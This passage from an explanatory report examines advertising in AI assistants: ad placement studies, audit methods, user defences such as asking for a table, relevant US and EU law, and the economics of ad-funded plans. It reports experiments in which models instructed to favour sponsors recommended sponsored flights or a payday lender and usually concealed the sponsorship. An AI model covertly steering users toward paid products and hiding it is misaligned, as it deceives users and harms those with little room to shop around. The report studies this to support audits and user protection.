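A more forceful approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they accept an answer. A product might ask users to commit to their own answer first, or make them wait for the assistant's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an experiment with 199 people, found that such designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

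Other versions have similar drawbacks. *PaperTrail* cites a trial in which withholding the direct answer reduced overreliance, but often took people longer and did not reliably make their reliance more appropriate. Presumably some people also rejected right answers. Biswas and Lin likewise summarise the research as finding that forcing can reduce overreliance but takes more effort.

Someone who sees a 20-second prompt 50 times a day loses about 17 minutes. A company would do better to show such prompts only when a mistake would be serious and the user could find it. Zheng and colleagues propose asking users to compare a finished plan with their own requirements, which is easier to follow than a general instruction to be careful.

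### Keeping ads apart from answers

Users need to know which parts of an answer an advertiser has paid to change. Some companies try to make this easy by keeping ads separate and leaving the answer unchanged. OpenAI does this, as does Microsoft, which puts ads below the answer in Copilot and adds an "ad voice" that explains how the ad relates to the conversation, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*.

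*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* describes a stricter way to put ads in a model's answers. The model first writes an answer without ads. Advertisers who have already submitted ads then compete to place them between the answer's paragraphs, and the system is not allowed to change the answer itself. Because the ads are submitted in advance, the company can screen them for false claims and label them.

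Advertisers in this design bid on broad subjects such as hotels or airlines, so they never see the conversation. This makes their bids less precise. A budget airline would like to pay more to reach families than business travellers, but it can make only one bid for "airlines". In a simulation with 100,000 advertisers and 100 possible positions, the auction took about 1.25 seconds on a laptop.

This protects each answer from the ads around it, but not from the company's wider interests. A company could still train its model to write answers that leave more room for ads.

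### Where readers want the ad

*LLMAdBench* tested how an ad's position and label affect readers. It added a short, relevant ad to the assistant's answer in 258 real conversations, in one of four positions and with or without a "Sponsored" label. Students and researchers compared the versions in pairs, making 18,576 judgments. The scores below add up to 1 across the four positions, apart from rounding, so 0.25 would mean no preference.

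| Position of the ad | Preferred overall: no label | Preferred overall: label | Easiest to notice: no label | Easiest to notice: label | Likeliest to click: no label | Likeliest to click: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Early in the answer | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Late in the answer | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
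| After the answer | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

Advertisers want people to notice and click on their ads, but readers liked unlabeled ads best late in the answer, where they were hardest to notice and attracted few clicks. When ads were labeled, readers preferred them after the answer, which was also the best position for clicks. A company that labels its ads can therefore please readers and still sell clicks, although advertisers who mainly want to be seen would prefer their ads to come first.

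Readers also rated the late, unlabelled position as the most trustworthy and least manipulative of the four. They may just have disliked interruptions. But a company that chose ad positions by these ratings would end up hiding its ads, so user satisfaction is as poor a guide here as it was for clarifying questions.

The clicks were hypothetical, since participants said which ad they would click if they had to choose one. A company also can't safely replace readers with a language model, because each of the eight leading models tested gave inconsistent verdicts in at least 24% of comparisons when the order of the two versions was swapped.

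### Labels, statements of intent and ad-free plans

Disclosing the assistant's goal roughly halved its persuasive effect in the political experiment, whereas "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect on book choices. Such disclosure is commercially difficult because advertisers have little reason to pay for persuasion that it weakens.

Ji and colleagues cite an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which an ordinary label on an ad for a product that users were looking for made the AI seem less neutral and reduced trust in it. That drop in trust was appropriate if the sponsorship influenced the recommendation, but if it didn't, the label led users to trust a sound answer less.

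An ad-free plan removes the advertiser's motive for people who can afford it. It doesn't make the answers more accurate, and subscribers may still use a model that the company trained with its free users in mind. Ads can also make an assistant less useful to the people who see them. In a survey of 1,000 American users that Ji and colleagues cite, 27% said they would be less willing to let an assistant personalise its answers if it carried ads. Someone who hides their budget or health problems from an assistant will get worse advice.

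### What an audit would have to measure

Users can't see whether payment has changed an answer, so somebody else has to find out. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* defines commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

influence = chance of recommending the product with the commercial intervention − chance without it

The brand in the earlier example appeared in 22% of answers with a campaign and 20% without, so the influence is two percentage points. The same calculation works for subtler effects, such as how often an assistant raises a doubt about a competitor. Observing what the assistant would have written without the intervention is difficult and usually requires the company's cooperation.

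Audits can also go badly wrong because of mundane technical errors. *Just Ask for a Table*, which repeated Wu and colleagues' experiments on sponsored flights, describes several mistakes in its own first attempt. The researchers used a language model to classify the answers but gave it too little room to finish its output, so assistants appeared to recommend the sponsored flight only 4.7% of the time. In another test, the classifier read the assistant's private reasoning as well as its reply, and counted the word "sponsoring" in that reasoning as telling the user about the sponsorship. The measured rate of concealment was therefore 3%, compared with about 96% in the original research.

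Even after the corrections, three classifiers gave sponsored recommendation rates of 47%, 65% and 71% for the same set of answers. Because the result depends so much on the classifier, a reassuring audit is weak evidence unless the auditors publish their code and data.

### Asking for a table

Users can also defend themselves against sponsored recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* instructed twelve models to favour sponsored airlines, then added one of four short requests to the user's message. Ten were open models, which anyone can download, and two were older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

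| What the user added | Sponsored flight recommended: ten open models | Sponsored flight recommended: two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

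The user's request for a table reduced recommendations of the sponsored flight more than anything the operator tried. When the researchers, acting as the operator, told GPT-4o to serve only the customer, it recommended that flight 26% of the time, down from 45%. When the user asked for a table, it never recommended the flight.

The title overstates how much the table helped. The user also asked the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and the sponsored flight always cost about twice as much, so the request nearly determined the answer. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked almost as well. The experiment shows that a user who states a clear criterion can override a sponsor's influence. This is harder when choosing a mattress or a novel, where price does little to identify the best option, and a table can't help if the assistant leaves the best option out of it.

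Users have to type an extra sentence and may miss a better but more expensive flight. The researchers did not try the requests on the payday-loan question, where the open models promoted the lender in 958 of 1,000 answers and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. They argue that someone in financial distress cannot shop around, so only safer models would help.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and in 2015 the commission explained how it applies the ban to native advertising. According to *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, an ad that people can't recognise as an ad counts as deceptive if it leads them to think it is neutral or comes from someone other than the advertiser.

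The authors conclude from this that assistants must mark every ad. That is a sensible precaution, but the legal test is whether people are misled, so an ad that is obvious to everyone may not need a label. The need is much clearer for a paid recommendation inside an answer, because the user has asked for the assistant's judgment. If a company falsely told users that advertisers had no influence on its answers, that promise could also be deceptive under the Act.

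In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from hiding commercial intent. It bans undisclosed paid promotion in editorial content and undisclosed payment for a higher place in search results. The Digital Services Act also requires online platforms to label each ad, name whoever paid for it and explain the main reasons a user is seeing it. It bars platforms from using minors' personal data to target ads at them. But the Act's definition of a platform centres on services that spread users' content to the public, and a private conversation with an assistant does not clearly fit that definition.

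The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. It also bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but covertly promoting a novel would be unlikely to cause that much harm.

These rules mostly require disclosure. None requires a company to prove that payment did not change its answers, which is what users most need to know.

Senator Edward Markey wants to go beyond disclosure for young people. Ji and colleagues report that in 2026 he introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, a bill that would stop chatbots from showing ads to minors, and asked seven AI companies how they keep their advertising safe. OpenAI already promises not to show ads to anyone it believes is under 18. A law would also bind its competitors and prevent OpenAI from changing the policy at will. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027,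 Markey will have to reintroduce it.

### Should ads pay for free assistants?

The companies' main argument for ads is that they fund access for people who can't or won't subscribe. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million consumer subscribers, so about one user in 18 pays. Each answer costs money to produce, so someone else has to pay for the answers the other 17 receive.

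Ji and colleagues examined this argument with a mathematical model of a company with no competitors that chooses the quality, price and number of ads for each of its plans. In the model, ads make the service less useful, but a better service makes the ads more valuable.

In this model, ads widen access because they make it worthwhile for the company to serve people who would otherwise get nothing useful. But other users lose, because plans with some ads get worse. Those plans then tempt people on the ad-free plan less, so the company can charge them more for the same service. A moderate limit on ads can leave consumers better off overall than either a ban or no limit.

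The result depends partly on the lack of competition. A real company that raised the price of its ad-free plan might lose customers to Claude, which has no ads on any plan. The model also assumes that the company can't secretly sell influence over the answers, the practice that worries critics most.

Critics argue that advertising money will weaken the separation between ads and answers. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop study, an assistant's sales talk worked far better than placement alone, and most people didn't notice it. Advertisers would pay far more for that kind of influence than for an ad box under the answer, and a company that sold it quietly might not get caught. Researchers have already designed auctions in which advertisers bid to influence the wording of an answer.

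Advertising still earns little per user, which adds to the pressure. In August 2026, ChatGPT's ads were earning $1 billion a year, or about $1.20 a year for each user who doesn't subscribe. That average includes people in countries without ads, so revenue can grow as ads reach them. But for ads to pay for a large share of free use, OpenAI will need to earn much more from each person, by showing more ads or more effective ones.

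Critics have been partly right about the ads themselves, since OpenAI has already relaxed some of its early limits on them, but nobody has shown that an advertiser changed what ChatGPT recommends. OpenAI has a strong reason to keep its promise that ads won't influence answers, because it could lose both subscribers and advertisers if it were caught breaking that promise. That reason is weaker if OpenAI is unlikely to be caught, so giving independent researchers the data to check would make the promise more credible.
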